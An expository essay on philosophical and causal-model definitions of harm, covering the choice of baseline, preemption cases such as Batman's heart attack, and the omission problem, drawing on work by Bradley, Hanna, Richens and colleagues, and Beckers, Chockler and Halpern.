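# Formal definitions of harm and the choice of a baseline

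## What a definition of harm compares, and the tools for comparing

Harm is a basic notion in ethics, medicine and law. Doctors learn the maxim "first, do no harm". John Stuart Mill held that a state may coerce its citizens only to prevent harm to others, and a court that finds negligence must first find that significant harm occurred. Philosophers nevertheless disagree about what harm is, and since 2022 computer scientists have added mathematical definitions. Most proposals start from the idea that to harm people is to leave them worse off.

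Suppose a cat scratches its owner's hand. She is worse off, and anyone would say that the cat harmed her. Calling her worse off compares her situation with another one, which Immerman calls the "baseline" in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. The choice of baseline hardly matters here, because the owner was better off a minute earlier and would also be better off now if the cat hadn't scratched her. In other cases, whether an event counts as harm depends on which baseline is used.

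The simplest baseline is the past. On this view, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she was before. This requires no speculation about what might have been, but it goes wrong when something else is affecting her well-being at the same time. Immerman describes a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor slows the decline without stopping it. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, even though the treatment helped. The baseline can also miss a harm, as in a case from Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. A boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. His well-being stays the same, but she has plainly harmed him. The past still has defenders as a baseline, including Unruh, who makes it one half of a two-part theory in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*.

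A different answer is that an event harms a person only if she is worse off than she would have been without it. In the doctor's case, this correctly implies that the treatment did not harm the patient, who would have declined faster without it.

One can also compare what people get with what they were entitled to. Immerman examines a version in which the baseline is the agent doing the "moral minimum", which means meeting every obligation and going no further. On this view, a neglected dog counts as harmed even if its owner would otherwise have beaten it. But people are sometimes obliged to do harm. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler has done what duty required, so the dog has lost nothing it was owed and does not count as harmed, even though its shoulder is injured.

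Some philosophers define harm without a comparison. On a non-comparative account, to harm someone is to cause them a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, whatever would have happened otherwise.

### The counterfactual comparative account

Of these answers, the world without the event has the most support. The *counterfactual comparative account* holds that an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off, on balance. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls it probably the most widely held account but argues against it.

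The words "on balance" limit the account to overall harm, rather than harm in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm. If you shove someone out of the path of a car and she skins her knee, you have harmed her *pro tanto* but benefited her overall, because the car would otherwise have hit her.

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the same idea with possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have gone. The test is whether the person fares better in the world most like ours in which the event does not happen. Carlson adds a refinement for events that have not happened. Whether escaping from a labour camp would benefit you depends on how you fare in the world in which you escape, compared with the world nearest to that one in which you stay inside. Your actual life is the wrong baseline because you are presumably not in a labour camp.

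The account is popular partly because it is simple and intuitive. It also isolates what an event contributed. A patient's disease is present both in the actual world and in the world without treatment, so the comparison doesn't attribute it to the treatment. Immerman likens this to the way medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones instead of comparing patients before and after treatment. The account can also count death as a harm if well-being means the total over a lifetime. Someone who dies painlessly tomorrow may never be in a bad state, but she loses the good years she would otherwise have had. The philosopher Duncan Purves has claimed that no rival account can accommodate this, but Johansson and Risberg think that several accounts based on causation can.

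The account lacks a method for finding the world without the event. Immerman imagines someone who bops you on the shoulder. If he had not done that, he would have pulled your hair; if he had done nothing to you at all, he would have pestered the person in the next seat. Both are worlds without the bop, but you fare better in the second. Adam Wingårdh argued more generally in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most standard cases, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that she would not have been.

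### Structural causal models

Calculating harm requires a method that gives a definite answer even where appealing to the nearest possible worlds may not. The usual tool is the structural causal model. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines this as a model containing a set of observable variables and a function for each that computes its value from its direct causes and one noise variable. The noise variables represent everything relevant that the model leaves out. They are independent of one another, and no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables. The noise is the only source of chance in the model, so the values of the noise variables determine the values of all the others.

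Here is an invented medicine with three variables. *T* is 1 if a patient takes the medicine and 0 if not. *R* is 1 if she has an allergic reaction. *D* is the number of days she is ill. The equations are:

- *T* = *c*, where *c* is the toss of a fair coin, as in a randomised trial.
- *R* = *T* × *a*, where *a* is 1 for the 10% of people with the allergy and 0 for everyone else.
- *D* = 10 − 4*T* + 7*R* + *s*, where *s* is the person's natural slowness to recover: −3, 0 or 3, each equally likely.

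So the medicine takes four days off the illness, and a reaction puts seven days on.

An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, do(*T* = 1) means that everybody takes the medicine, however the coin lands. Since *s* averages zero and one patient in ten has a reaction, the illness then lasts 10 − 4 + 0.7 = 6.7 days on average. Under do(*T* = 0) it lasts 10 days on average, so the medicine shortens the illness by an average of 3.3 days.

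A *counterfactual* concerns one patient whose history is already known. Suppose Maria took the medicine, had a reaction and was ill for 16 days. The counterfactual question is how long she would have been ill without the medicine. Calculating the answer takes three steps.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. Maria reacted, so *a* = 1. Her 16 days equal 10 − 4 + 7 + *s*, so *s* = 3: she is someone who recovers slowly.
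2. Change the action. Replace the equation for *T* with *T* = 0, and keep Maria's *a* and *s* as they are.
3. Recompute. Without the medicine there is no reaction, so *R* = 0 and *D* = 10 + 3 = 13 days.

On the counterfactual comparative account, then, the medicine harmed Maria by three days, even though it is good on average. When there is less evidence, the first step gives only probabilities for the noise, and the last step gives a probability for each possible outcome.

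The model replaces the vague "nearest world" with an exactly specified one, which has the same noise and one altered equation. This removes the indeterminacy Wingårdh complains of, but only by assumption. Someone who doubts there is any fact about how long Maria would have been ill will also doubt there is a fact about her *s*.

### Why averages do not settle the counterfactual

A large trial would reveal the 3.3 days and the whole spread of outcomes in each group, but not whether the third equation is right, because a different equation fits the same data.

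Suppose that people who are slow to throw off the illness are also slow to clear the drug from their bodies, so that it works longer in them. In the new equation *s* still lengthens the illness of untreated patients, but it shortens the illness of treated ones: for them, *D* = 10 − 4 + 7*R* − *s*. For patients without the allergy, the two models give these days of illness:

| Natural recovery | Untreated, both models | Treated, first model | Treated, second model |
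|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (*s* = −3) | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Average (*s* = 0) | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Slow (*s* = 3) | 13 | 9 | 3 |

The two "treated" columns hold the same three numbers in a different order. Since the three types are equally common and nobody can see a patient's type, the trial data look the same under either model. This is also true of patients with the allergy, whose treated figures are each seven days higher.

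Ben took the medicine, had no reaction and was ill for nine days. In the first model, he recovers slowly and would have been ill for 13 days without the medicine, so it shortened his illness by four days and benefited him. In the second, he recovers fast and would have been ill for seven days without it, so it lengthened his illness by two days and harmed him. A larger trial would not help to choose between the models, because each patient goes into only one group.

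Averaging over many patients does not remove the difference either. Richens and colleagues use the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability, among cases where both the supposed cause and the outcome occurred, that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. Suppose the outcome is an illness of nine days or more, which four in ten treated patients have. The medicine was necessary for the long illness in one out of twelve such patients in the first model and in ten out of twelve in the second. As Richens and colleagues point out, the probability of necessity combines what happens to a person under two incompatible conditions. Nobody can observe both, so it cannot be calculated from data alone, but it can be calculated from the right causal model.

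### The inputs to a question about harm

The figure of three days for Maria's harm depends on several decisions made before any arithmetic. Any comparative verdict about harm requires the same decisions, even if no one writes them down.

- **A causal model.** Ben's case shows how much hangs on it.
- **A measure of well-being.** Here it was days of illness. Richens and colleagues use a utility function, which assigns a number to each combination of action, circumstances and outcome, and it has to represent the preferences of the person affected, whatever the agent happens to want.
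- **A baseline.** Here it was no medicine. Suppose instead that the usual practice is to give an older drug that takes two days off the illness and never causes a reaction. Against that baseline, the harm to Maria rises from three days to five. Richens and colleagues compare with the result of a "default action", which for a medicine might be a placebo and for a negligent decision the standard clinical policy. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare with a "default utility", a level of well-being and not an action.
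- **A choice of causal routes, if one wants it.** The medicine affects Maria's illness by two routes, directly (four days fewer) and through the reaction (seven days more). Along both routes together the harm is three days. Along the route through the reaction alone it is seven.

So two people can agree about everything that happened to Maria and still disagree about how much the medicine harmed her. They may not notice that they have different baselines in mind.

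### Bradley's challenge

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley reviewed attempts to define harm and concluded that the notion was "a Frankensteinian jumble". He argued that moral theory should replace it with more coherent notions, and that harm deserved to "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

He based this on counterexamples to the comparative account that seemed fatal to him, including preemption, where one cause of an injury forestalls another that would have been as bad or worse. Carlson has since added a case that needs no rival cause. A machine picks one of two coins and tosses it. The first coin wins you $2,000 if it lands heads and $1,000 if it lands tails. The second loses you $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. Suppose the machine tosses the first coin and it lands tails. It would otherwise have landed heads and won you $2,000,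 so on the counterfactual comparative account you were harmed by winning $1,000. By the same reasoning, losing $1,000 on the second coin benefits you. Yet you have no reason to prefer the loss, so the account fails to capture harm if harm is something people have reason to avoid.

Not everyone draws Bradley's conclusion. Alastair Norcross, as Carlson describes him, holds that facts about harm are only facts about how the outcomes of alternative actions compare. On that view there is no point in searching for the one correct baseline, but "do no harm" also becomes hard to follow, since nearly every act is worse for someone than some alternative and better than another. In *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*, Folland (2025) examines several arguments for scepticism, including the claims that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and finds that none makes a good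 case. Johansson and Risberg propose that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely, and they leave "adversely affect" unanalysed because they think people already understand it well enough.

That may be true of people. Beckers and colleagues, who quote Bradley's verdict at the start of their paper, reply that automated systems already make decisions that can injure someone, and that these systems need a formal definition because they have no informal understanding of harm to fall back on. They think causal models, which the philosophical definitions had not used, now make one possible. Bradley's complaint could still apply to the definition's inputs. If users can adjust the baseline case by case until the verdict looks right, the jumble has only moved into the baseline.

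## A heart attack just before a fatal cannonball: harm that would have happened anyway

One of the two objections that Ben Bradley thought most serious for the counterfactual comparative account comes from a story about Batman, who drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body. It would have killed him had he still been alive, but Bradley thought the heart attack plainly harmed him anyway.

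The counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm Batman. In the nearest world without the heart attack, the cannonball is already in the air and kills him a millisecond later. Leaving aside any difference in pain, that life is as good as his actual one, so the heart attack did not make him worse off. The cannonball did not harm him either, since the heart attack would have killed him without it. On this account, then, no event harms Batman, even though he loses the rest of his life.

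This is *preemption*, in which one cause keeps another from taking effect. In *overdetermination*, two sufficient causes act at once. Suppose X and Y independently shoot Z at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Z would still have died if only one of them had fired, so the account implies that neither shooting harmed him.

### Holding the cannonball fixed

If a cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened (a but-for cause), then the heart attack did not cause Batman's death. David Lewis used cases like this, known as preemption, to argue that causation can't be that simple, a point that Beckers and colleagues say everyone now accepts. They therefore define harm using *actual causes*, which can bring about an outcome even if something else would otherwise have done so.

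To identify actual causes they use the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which keeps the but-for test but lets you hold some facts fixed while you apply it. Take a causal model *M* and a setting *u* of its background variables. The symbol ⊨ means that a statement is true in that situation, and square brackets enclose an intervention. *X* stands for one or more variables. Then *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x*′ is an actual cause of outcome φ rather than outcome φ′ under these conditions:

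- AC1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ φ. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: For some set of variables *W* whose actual values are *w*, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] φ′, where φ′ rules out φ. In words: change the supposed cause, keep *W* as it actually was, and the other outcome follows.
- AC3: *X* is minimal. No smaller part of *X* would do the job alone, so a cause contains nothing irrelevant.

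If *W* is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test.

The model of Batman's death has five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. *H* is the heart attack, *C* is the cannonball hitting him, and *D* is his death. The other two record how he dies: *S* is his heart stopping and *K* is the cannonball killing him. The equations are:

- *S* = *H*. His heart stops if he has the heart attack.
- *K* = ¬*S* ∧ *C*. The cannonball kills him if it hits him and his heart has not already stopped.
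- *D* = *S* ∨ *K*. He dies if either thing kills him.

| | *H* | *C* | *S* | *K* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, holding *K* at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row satisfies AC1, because Batman had a heart attack and died. The heart attack fails the but-for test in the middle row. But the cannonball did not actually kill him, so AC2 permits holding *K* at 0, and in the bottom row he lives. AC3 holds trivially because the cause is a single variable. The heart attack therefore caused his death. If the default utility, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm, is the utility of being alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

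The bottom row describes an odd world, in which a flaming cannonball hits a living man and does not kill him. It removes the cannonball's fatal effect to isolate the effect of the heart attack, and isn't meant to predict what would have happened.

The definition also correctly counts the heart attack, but not the cannonball, as a cause of Batman's death. If you set *C* to 0, Batman still dies of the heart attack, whichever other variables you hold at their actual values.

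These verdicts depend on including *K*. Suppose a modeller leaves out *S* and *K* and writes *D* = *H* ∨ *C*. AC2 lets you hold *C* only at its actual value, which is 1 because the cannonball did hit Batman, and he then dies with or without the heart attack. Only the two events together now pass the test, so the heart attack and the cannonball are two parts of a single cause. The same happens with the two people who shoot Z, but there the verdict seems right, since neither bullet hit first. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute a model and that the verdict may change with it. They argue for causal models on the ground that people can't have that dispute properly without spelling out the causal structure.

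### The drowning soldier

The freedom to hold variables fixed can also lead to a verdict of harm where there seems to be none. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning in a river. His officer stands on the bank and has a duty to help him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. Sharpshooter 1 will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and Sharpshooter 2 will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and Sharpshooter 2 kills the soldier.

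Let *R* be the rescue attempt, *S*₁ and *S*₂ the two shots, and *D* the soldier's death. Then *S*₁ = *R*, *S*₂ = ¬*R*, and *D* = ¬(*R* ∧ ¬*S*₁ ∧ ¬*S*₂), so the soldier lives only if the officer rescues him and nobody shoots.

| | *R* | *S*₁ | *S*₂ | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescue attempt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rescue attempt, holding *S*₁ at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

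The soldier was going to die whatever the officer did. But Sharpshooter 1 did not fire, so AC2 permits holding *S*₁ at 0. With *S*₁ held there, a rescue would have worked, so the officer's decision is an actual cause of the death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of death, since otherwise even Sharpshooter 2 would not count as harming the soldier. The officer therefore counts as harming him too. Richens and colleagues conclude that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Their own definition compares the two decisions with nothing held fixed, and gives a harm of zero.

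Defenders of the causal definition could first object that the model has no variable for drowning. Sharpshooter 2 therefore does not count as a cause of the death, because without his shot the officer is still on the bank and the equation still gives *D* = 1. The remedy that worked for Batman works here too. Let *B* = *S*₁ ∨ *S*₂ stand for a bullet killing the soldier, let *N* = ¬*R* ∧ ¬*B* stand for his drowning, and let *D* = *B* ∨ *N*. The soldier did not in fact drown, so AC2 permits holding *N* at 0, and Sharpshooter 2 correctly becomes a cause. Unfortunately, the officer still counts as a cause too, by the same reasoning as before.

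Another answer is to lower the default utility. Beckers and colleagues let it vary with the context, and one might say that a soldier in this position could not expect to survive. But the officer and the sharpshooter act in the same context, so if the default is low enough that one of them does no harm, neither does the other. The defender would need a separate default for each person's act, which the definition does not provide. Their stricter grade of harm does not help either, because it excludes acts whose alternative would have been worse, and here the alternative would have been exactly as bad.

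The defender could also accept the verdict and deny that it matters. Sharpshooter 2 did fire because the officer stayed put, so perhaps the officer harmed the soldier but was blameless. This position is consistent, but it makes harm a poor guide to action. In the model with drowning added, swimming out would also have counted as harming the soldier, so an officer told to do no harm would have had no permissible option.

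The best reply may be that the rival definition depends on a human choice at the same point. Richens and colleagues handle preemption by counting harm only along selected causal routes. When Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, they leave out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve and so find that Alice harmed Bob. The same method could find that the officer did harm or that he did not, and they conclude that he did not because the harm that ignores Sharpshooter 1 is "not the harm query we are interested in". Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller tailor the result. They have a point, but their own definition avoids the choice only by accepting any set of variables that works. Neither paper gives a rule that would permit ignoring the cannonball and forbid ignoring Sharpshooter 1, although each would have killed if things had gone differently.

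### Several events that do harm together

Hanna thinks the original verdict on Batman needs no correction. He grants that the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect, since it hurt and was one of a group of events that together deprived him of his future. But on Hanna's view, it harmed Batman overall only if it was more painful than the cannonball would have been. Bradley conceded that this view has some merit, since Batman probably would not have cared which of the two killed him if he had known he was about to die anyway.

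Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* gives a further argument for the same verdict. Suppose someone is about to die and you kill her in a slightly less painful way. It seems that you have not harmed her, all things considered. It would then be strange if killing her in exactly the way she was about to die harmed her enormously, since that death would be only slightly more painful.

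Without the heart attack, the cannonball would still have killed Batman, so Hanna needs to consider the group of events together. The idea of harm by a group comes from Derek Parfit, and Neil Feit developed it in 2015 under the name *plural harm*. X's and Y's shots can together harm Z though neither does alone, just as pearls can form a circle though no single pearl does. In *Plural harm* (2023), Carlson, Johansson and Risberg state the simplest version of the idea and then argue against it. On this version, a group of events harms a person if she would have been better off had none of them occurred, and no smaller group within it passes the same test. Like AC3, the second requirement excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing when X and Y fired.

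If three people shoot Z and any two of the bullets would have been enough to kill him, the simple version implies that each pair of shots harmed him but that the three together did not. Feit therefore added that any combination of harmful groups is itself harmful. Carlson and colleagues respond with the case of a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. One pill would have cured it, and taking both also gives him heartburn.

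He would have been better off without pill A, since pill B alone would have cured the headache without causing heartburn. He would also have been better off without pill B, for the same reason. So each pill harmed him, and on Feit's rule the two together harmed him. But without either pill he would still have had the headache, which is worse than the heartburn, so the two together also benefited him. This is a contradiction, because nothing can be both harmful and beneficial to the same person overall. Jedenheim Edling (2022) proposed a new version of plural harm to deal with more kinds of preemption, but Carlson and colleagues show that the painkillers produce the same contradiction in that version.

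Feit could avoid the contradiction by going back to the simple version, or by denying that benefit is the mirror image of harm. Carlson and colleagues find the denial arbitrary, because the comparative account is just as plausible for benefit as for harm. Against the simple version, they describe a case in which X and Y each inject Z with a substance that is harmless alone, and the mixture kills him. This is as clear a case as any of two acts harming someone together. But Z would have survived without X's injection, so that injection passes the test by itself and the pair does not count. AC3 likewise counts each injection as a cause of the death, but not the pair. That seems less serious for a theory of causes, which is not meant to explain how events do harm together.

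Their most telling case for Batman is one in which X shoots Z dead and Y, who would have killed Z if X had not, then shoots the corpse. All the versions of plural harm that they discuss put Y's shot in the harmful group with X's, even though Y's bullet didn't affect Z's well-being. The result is the same if a heart attack and a cannonball replace the two shots. Plural harm can explain why Batman suffered a harm, but it doesn't identify the heart attack as the cause. The causal model does, because of *K*.

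### When the attacker would have done worse

Alastair Norcross devised a preemption case that is harder to dismiss than Batman's. Bobby Knight gets angry with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight has been learning to manage his anger, and without using what he learned, he would have dismembered Phil. On the counterfactual comparative account, the choking benefited Phil. As Bradley remarked, a person could then turn their assaults into benefits by becoming "a rage-filled lunatic" who would otherwise do much worse.

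Here the worse alternative comes from Knight himself, not from a second killer, so a different baseline can solve the problem without holding anything fixed. On the definition of Beckers and colleagues, for example, it is enough that Phil would have been unhurt if Knight had taken another of his options and left him alone. Philosophers who want to keep a comparative account have mostly tried to explain why that is the right comparison.

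Hanna's answer depends on whether Knight acted freely. If Knight had so little control that choking Phil was the only way to stop himself from dismembering him, Hanna accepts that the choking was a benefit overall. If Knight acted freely, he could have refrained from hurting Phil at all. For free acts, Hanna therefore compares what happened with the nearest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act *of that type*. The agent's intentions determine the type. Since Knight intended both to hurt Phil and to restrain himself, Hanna has to add that only "fundamental" intentions count, meaning those that take priority in explaining what the agent does. Knight restrained himself only as part of a plan to hurt Phil, so the choking was an attempt to hurt, and Phil would have been better off without any such attempt.

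Immerman replies with a version of the case in which Knight has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If Knight had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him with the bat, which would have been worse for Phil than the choking. Knight's fundamental intention would then have been different, so Hanna's account compares the choking with the beating and implies that the choking did not harm Phil. It is hard to believe that Knight's odd views about improving people could determine whether the choking harmed Phil.

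Immerman's own proposal is simpler. You harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have gone about his business in peace. The proposal also avoids wrongly classifying some acts as harmful. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with kind words, and would otherwise have bought her a meal that cheered her up more. The counterfactual comparative account implies that your kind words harmed her. Immerman's account implies that they did not, because she is better off than if you had done nothing.

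However, the account does not solve the Batman case. Immerman suggests extending it to events by asking what would have happened if the event had done nothing to the victim. If the heart attack had done nothing to Batman, the cannonball would have killed him, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Immerman faces the same difficulty with two rival gangsters under orders to kill a politician called Paul. One kills Paul, knowing that the other would have done it otherwise, and the account implies that the killer did not harm Paul. Immerman points out that the standard account does no better, and adds that one can still ask whether a set of actions was harmful as a whole, which returns to the idea of plural harm.

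In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) challenge the account in cases with a single agent, where it looked strongest. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the account implies that the singing harmed Brian. If the kick is softer and the song nicer, so that Brian would have been worse off if Alexander had done nothing, the account implies that the kick was harmless.

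They go through several revisions. One compares the singing with a world in which Alexander neither sings nor does anything *instead* of singing. But Alexander may be kicking only to show that he can sing at the same time. If he did nothing in place of the song, he would not kick either, so the song again counts as harmful. Another revision counts an act as harmful if it would have been worse than nothing had it been the agent's only act. This wrongly implies that a woman does harm with each injection when she gives someone two chemicals that cause great pain separately but great pleasure together.

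These objections seem decisive against the account as Immerman words it, but a structural causal model can avoid them. The song and the kick are separate variables, so an intervention that stops the song doesn't change the kick, whatever Alexander's motives. If doing nothing is the default for the one act under assessment, the verdicts on the singing, the kicks, the chemicals and Knight's choking are all correct. The gangster and cannonball cases, in which something else would have caused the damage, remain unsolved.

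Thieme (2024) argues in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* that the trouble arises because the counterfactual comparative account evaluates every act by the same criterion. According to Thieme, a situation raises prudential questions, which concern what is good for the person involved, and only some acts, the "relevant alternatives", bear directly on them. A revised account should give those alternatives priority. This would explain why dismemberment seems the wrong thing to compare with choking. The proposal works only if we can identify the relevant alternatives without first deciding who harmed whom. Hanna turned to fundamental intentions to meet the same requirement.

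Johansson and Risberg doubt that any such revision will work. In *The preemption problem* (2019), they examined several attempts to rescue the comparative account, including Hanna's, and argued that all of them fail. They took the repeated failures as a sign, though not a proof, that philosophers should abandon the account. With Carlson, they later argued that the account fails because no purely counterfactual analysis can capture the adverse effect on well-being that they think harm consists in. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at LSE, also rejects counterfactual accounts but thinks that objections from special cases have limited force. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg's explanation goes further than the cases so far support, because AC2 is itself a counterfactual test and gives the right answer about the cannonball. The drowning soldier case shows that there must be limits on what we hold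 fixed, but it leaves open whether a stricter rule would work.

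## Golf clubs never given and a tip withheld: harm or failure to benefit

Bradley's other serious objection to the counterfactual comparative account is what philosophers call the *omission problem*. Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him.

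Accepting the verdict would mean accepting many others like it. Batman could also have baked Robin a cake or given him the money in his pocket, and he could have done the same for almost anyone else. In a reply to Hanna that is also called *Harm*, Tanya de Villiers-Botha (2018) points out that most of us would then be harming most people most of the time. She asks why anyone should bother to avoid harm if it is everywhere and inevitable.

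Hanna tries to limit the problem by applying the account only to events. If Batman has $100 in his pocket and does not give it to Robin, nothing has happened, so the account does not apply. De Villiers-Botha replies that this works only if Batman never considers giving Robin the money, because deciding against a gift is an event. Batman could then be doing harm if he thought about Robin and decided to keep the money, but not if he never thought about anyone else. Hanna does not use this defence for the golf clubs, since Batman did make a decision about those. He accepts that Batman harmed Robin in that case, but holds that the failure to benefit him is not the whole reason.

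### Two stories with the same model

Beckers and colleagues compare the golf clubs with a second case, in which Batman considers tipping his waiter but decides to keep the money. It sounds natural to say that he harmed the waiter if this happens in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not if it happens in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

A causal model of either story needs only two variables. Let *G* be 1 if Batman hands over the item (the golf clubs or the tip), and let *O* be 1 if the other man ends up with it. The only equation is *O* = *G*.

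| | *G* | *O* | Utility for Robin or the waiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| If Batman had given | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Golf clubs may be worth more than a tip, but this doesn't affect the comparison, since a large enough tip would make the utilities equal. In both stories, Batman's decision is a but-for cause of the other man's going without, and the other man would have been better off with the gift. A definition that uses only the equations and the utilities must therefore classify both cases the same way. Either most people are wrong about one of the cases, or the definition needs another input.

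### Default actions and default utilities

Richens and colleagues measure harm by how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead. If the agent did take the default action, the harm is zero, because the two situations are the same.

In Richens and colleagues' version of the golf clubs story, Alice keeps the clubs and Bob goes without. Alice has no obligation to give them to him, so the default is that she keeps them, and she does no harm. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and withholding them harms Bob by their full value to him. Similarly, a doctor who fails to give a dying patient the treatment that clinical guidelines require can count as harming the patient, because the doctor's default is to treat. A passer-by with no duty of care who also does nothing cannot, though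 Richens and colleagues add that this failure to help may still be reprehensible.

Beckers and colleagues attach the default to the outcome instead. In their definition, *u* gives the utility of each outcome and *d* is the default utility. An event *X* = *x* that leads to outcome *O* = *o* harms a person if there are an alternative *x*′ and an outcome *o*′ that satisfy two conditions:

- H1: *u*(*O* = *o*) < *d*. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
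- H2: The alternative outcome *o*′ has a higher utility than *o*, and the person got *o* instead of *o*′ because *X* was *x* and not *x*′. The event caused this outcome instead of a better one.

"Caused" here means actual causation, as in the case of Batman's heart attack. H2 alone is close to a definition the philosopher Thomas Bontly proposed in 2016, and H1 is the addition.

Beckers and colleagues explain why they also need the comparison in H2. For some diseases, surgery can bring only temporary relief, and an unsuccessful operation kills the patient. If the default is full health, even a successful operation causes an outcome below the default. It would be strange to call that outcome a harm, since nothing better was possible, and H2 keeps the definition from counting it as one.

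H2 holds for both the golf clubs and the tip, because keeping the thing rather than giving it caused the other man to have nothing, which is worse than having it. The verdict therefore depends on H1. Nothing in the story suggests that Robin could expect golf clubs, so the default is 0, the utility of having none. His actual utility is also 0, which is not below the default, so Batman did not harm him. For an American waiter, the default is 1, the utility of getting a tip, so H1 holds and Batman harmed him. For a waiter in a country without tipping, the default is again 0, so Batman did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues also change the golf story so that Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddie, at the start of every season. Robin can now expect clubs, so Batman harms him by keeping them.

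The default also affects how much harm there is. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern define the harm relative to a particular alternative as

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*)),

and they take the largest value over all the alternatives for which H2's causal condition holds. The "min" means that a person's failure to rise above the default never counts as harm.

Their example is a restaurant bill of $100. The utility of a tip is its size in dollars divided by 100, and the customary tip is 20%, so *d* = 0.2. Alice has only $5 with her, and the restaurant accepts tips only in cash. If she leaves the $5, she does no harm, because she could not have given the waiter more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Now suppose she has $30. Leaving $5 then does a harm of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, but any tip of $20 or more does none. The waiter would be happiest with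 the whole $30, but if Alice tips $20 and keeps $10, she merely fails to benefit him.

They also allow an interval of defaults. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a present costing between $15 and $20, a cheaper one counts as a harm, a more expensive one as a benefit, and one within that range as neither. The usual treatment of harm and benefit as mirror images does not allow for this middle range.

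### A robbery and an allergic reaction

Both devices give the expected results for the golf clubs and the tip once someone has chosen the default. Their results differ when the agent does nothing wrong but someone still ends up badly off.

In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice again has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs and decides not to. She does not know that Eve plans to rob Bob. Eve would not dare to rob him if he were holding a golf club, but he has none, and she robs him.

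Suppose that Bob's utility is 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if he has no clubs and is not robbed, and 1 if he has the clubs and is not robbed. The default utility must be above 0, since otherwise even Eve would not count as harming him, and 0.5 is the natural choice. H1 then holds for Alice's decision too, because Bob's actual utility is 0. H2 holds because his utility would have been 1 if she had given him the clubs. So Alice harmed Bob. Richens and colleagues think this is wrong because she only failed to benefit him, just as she would have without Eve. If keeping the clubs is the default action, the harm is zero.

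Beckers and colleagues accept that Alice harmed Bob. They say that causing someone to have no golf clubs is very different from causing someone to be robbed. They treat harm as morally neutral, so Alice can harm Bob without deserving blame, just as a forest fire can harm people although nobody blames it.

That answer is consistent, but it brings back the omission problem. Once Eve has pushed Bob below the default, Alice satisfies H1 and H2, but so does the neighbour who thought of visiting him that evening, if a visitor would have scared Eve away. The default utility excludes omissions only while the person affected is at or above it. When someone falls below it, every omission that would have helped can count as a harm, unless the modeller leaves the relevant people out of the model. Someone in lasting poverty would be harmed by everyone who could have sent money and did not.

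Using the default action as the baseline has the opposite problem. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable medicine to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction much worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, though accidentally. But if the default is to follow the clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero.

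Richens and colleagues reply that they never meant the default action to be harmless in itself. An action does no harm compared with itself, just as a drug has no effect compared with itself. Anyone asking about harm has to specify a baseline, and people who ask whether a medicine harmed someone usually mean compared with no treatment. With that baseline, the doctor did harm the patient.

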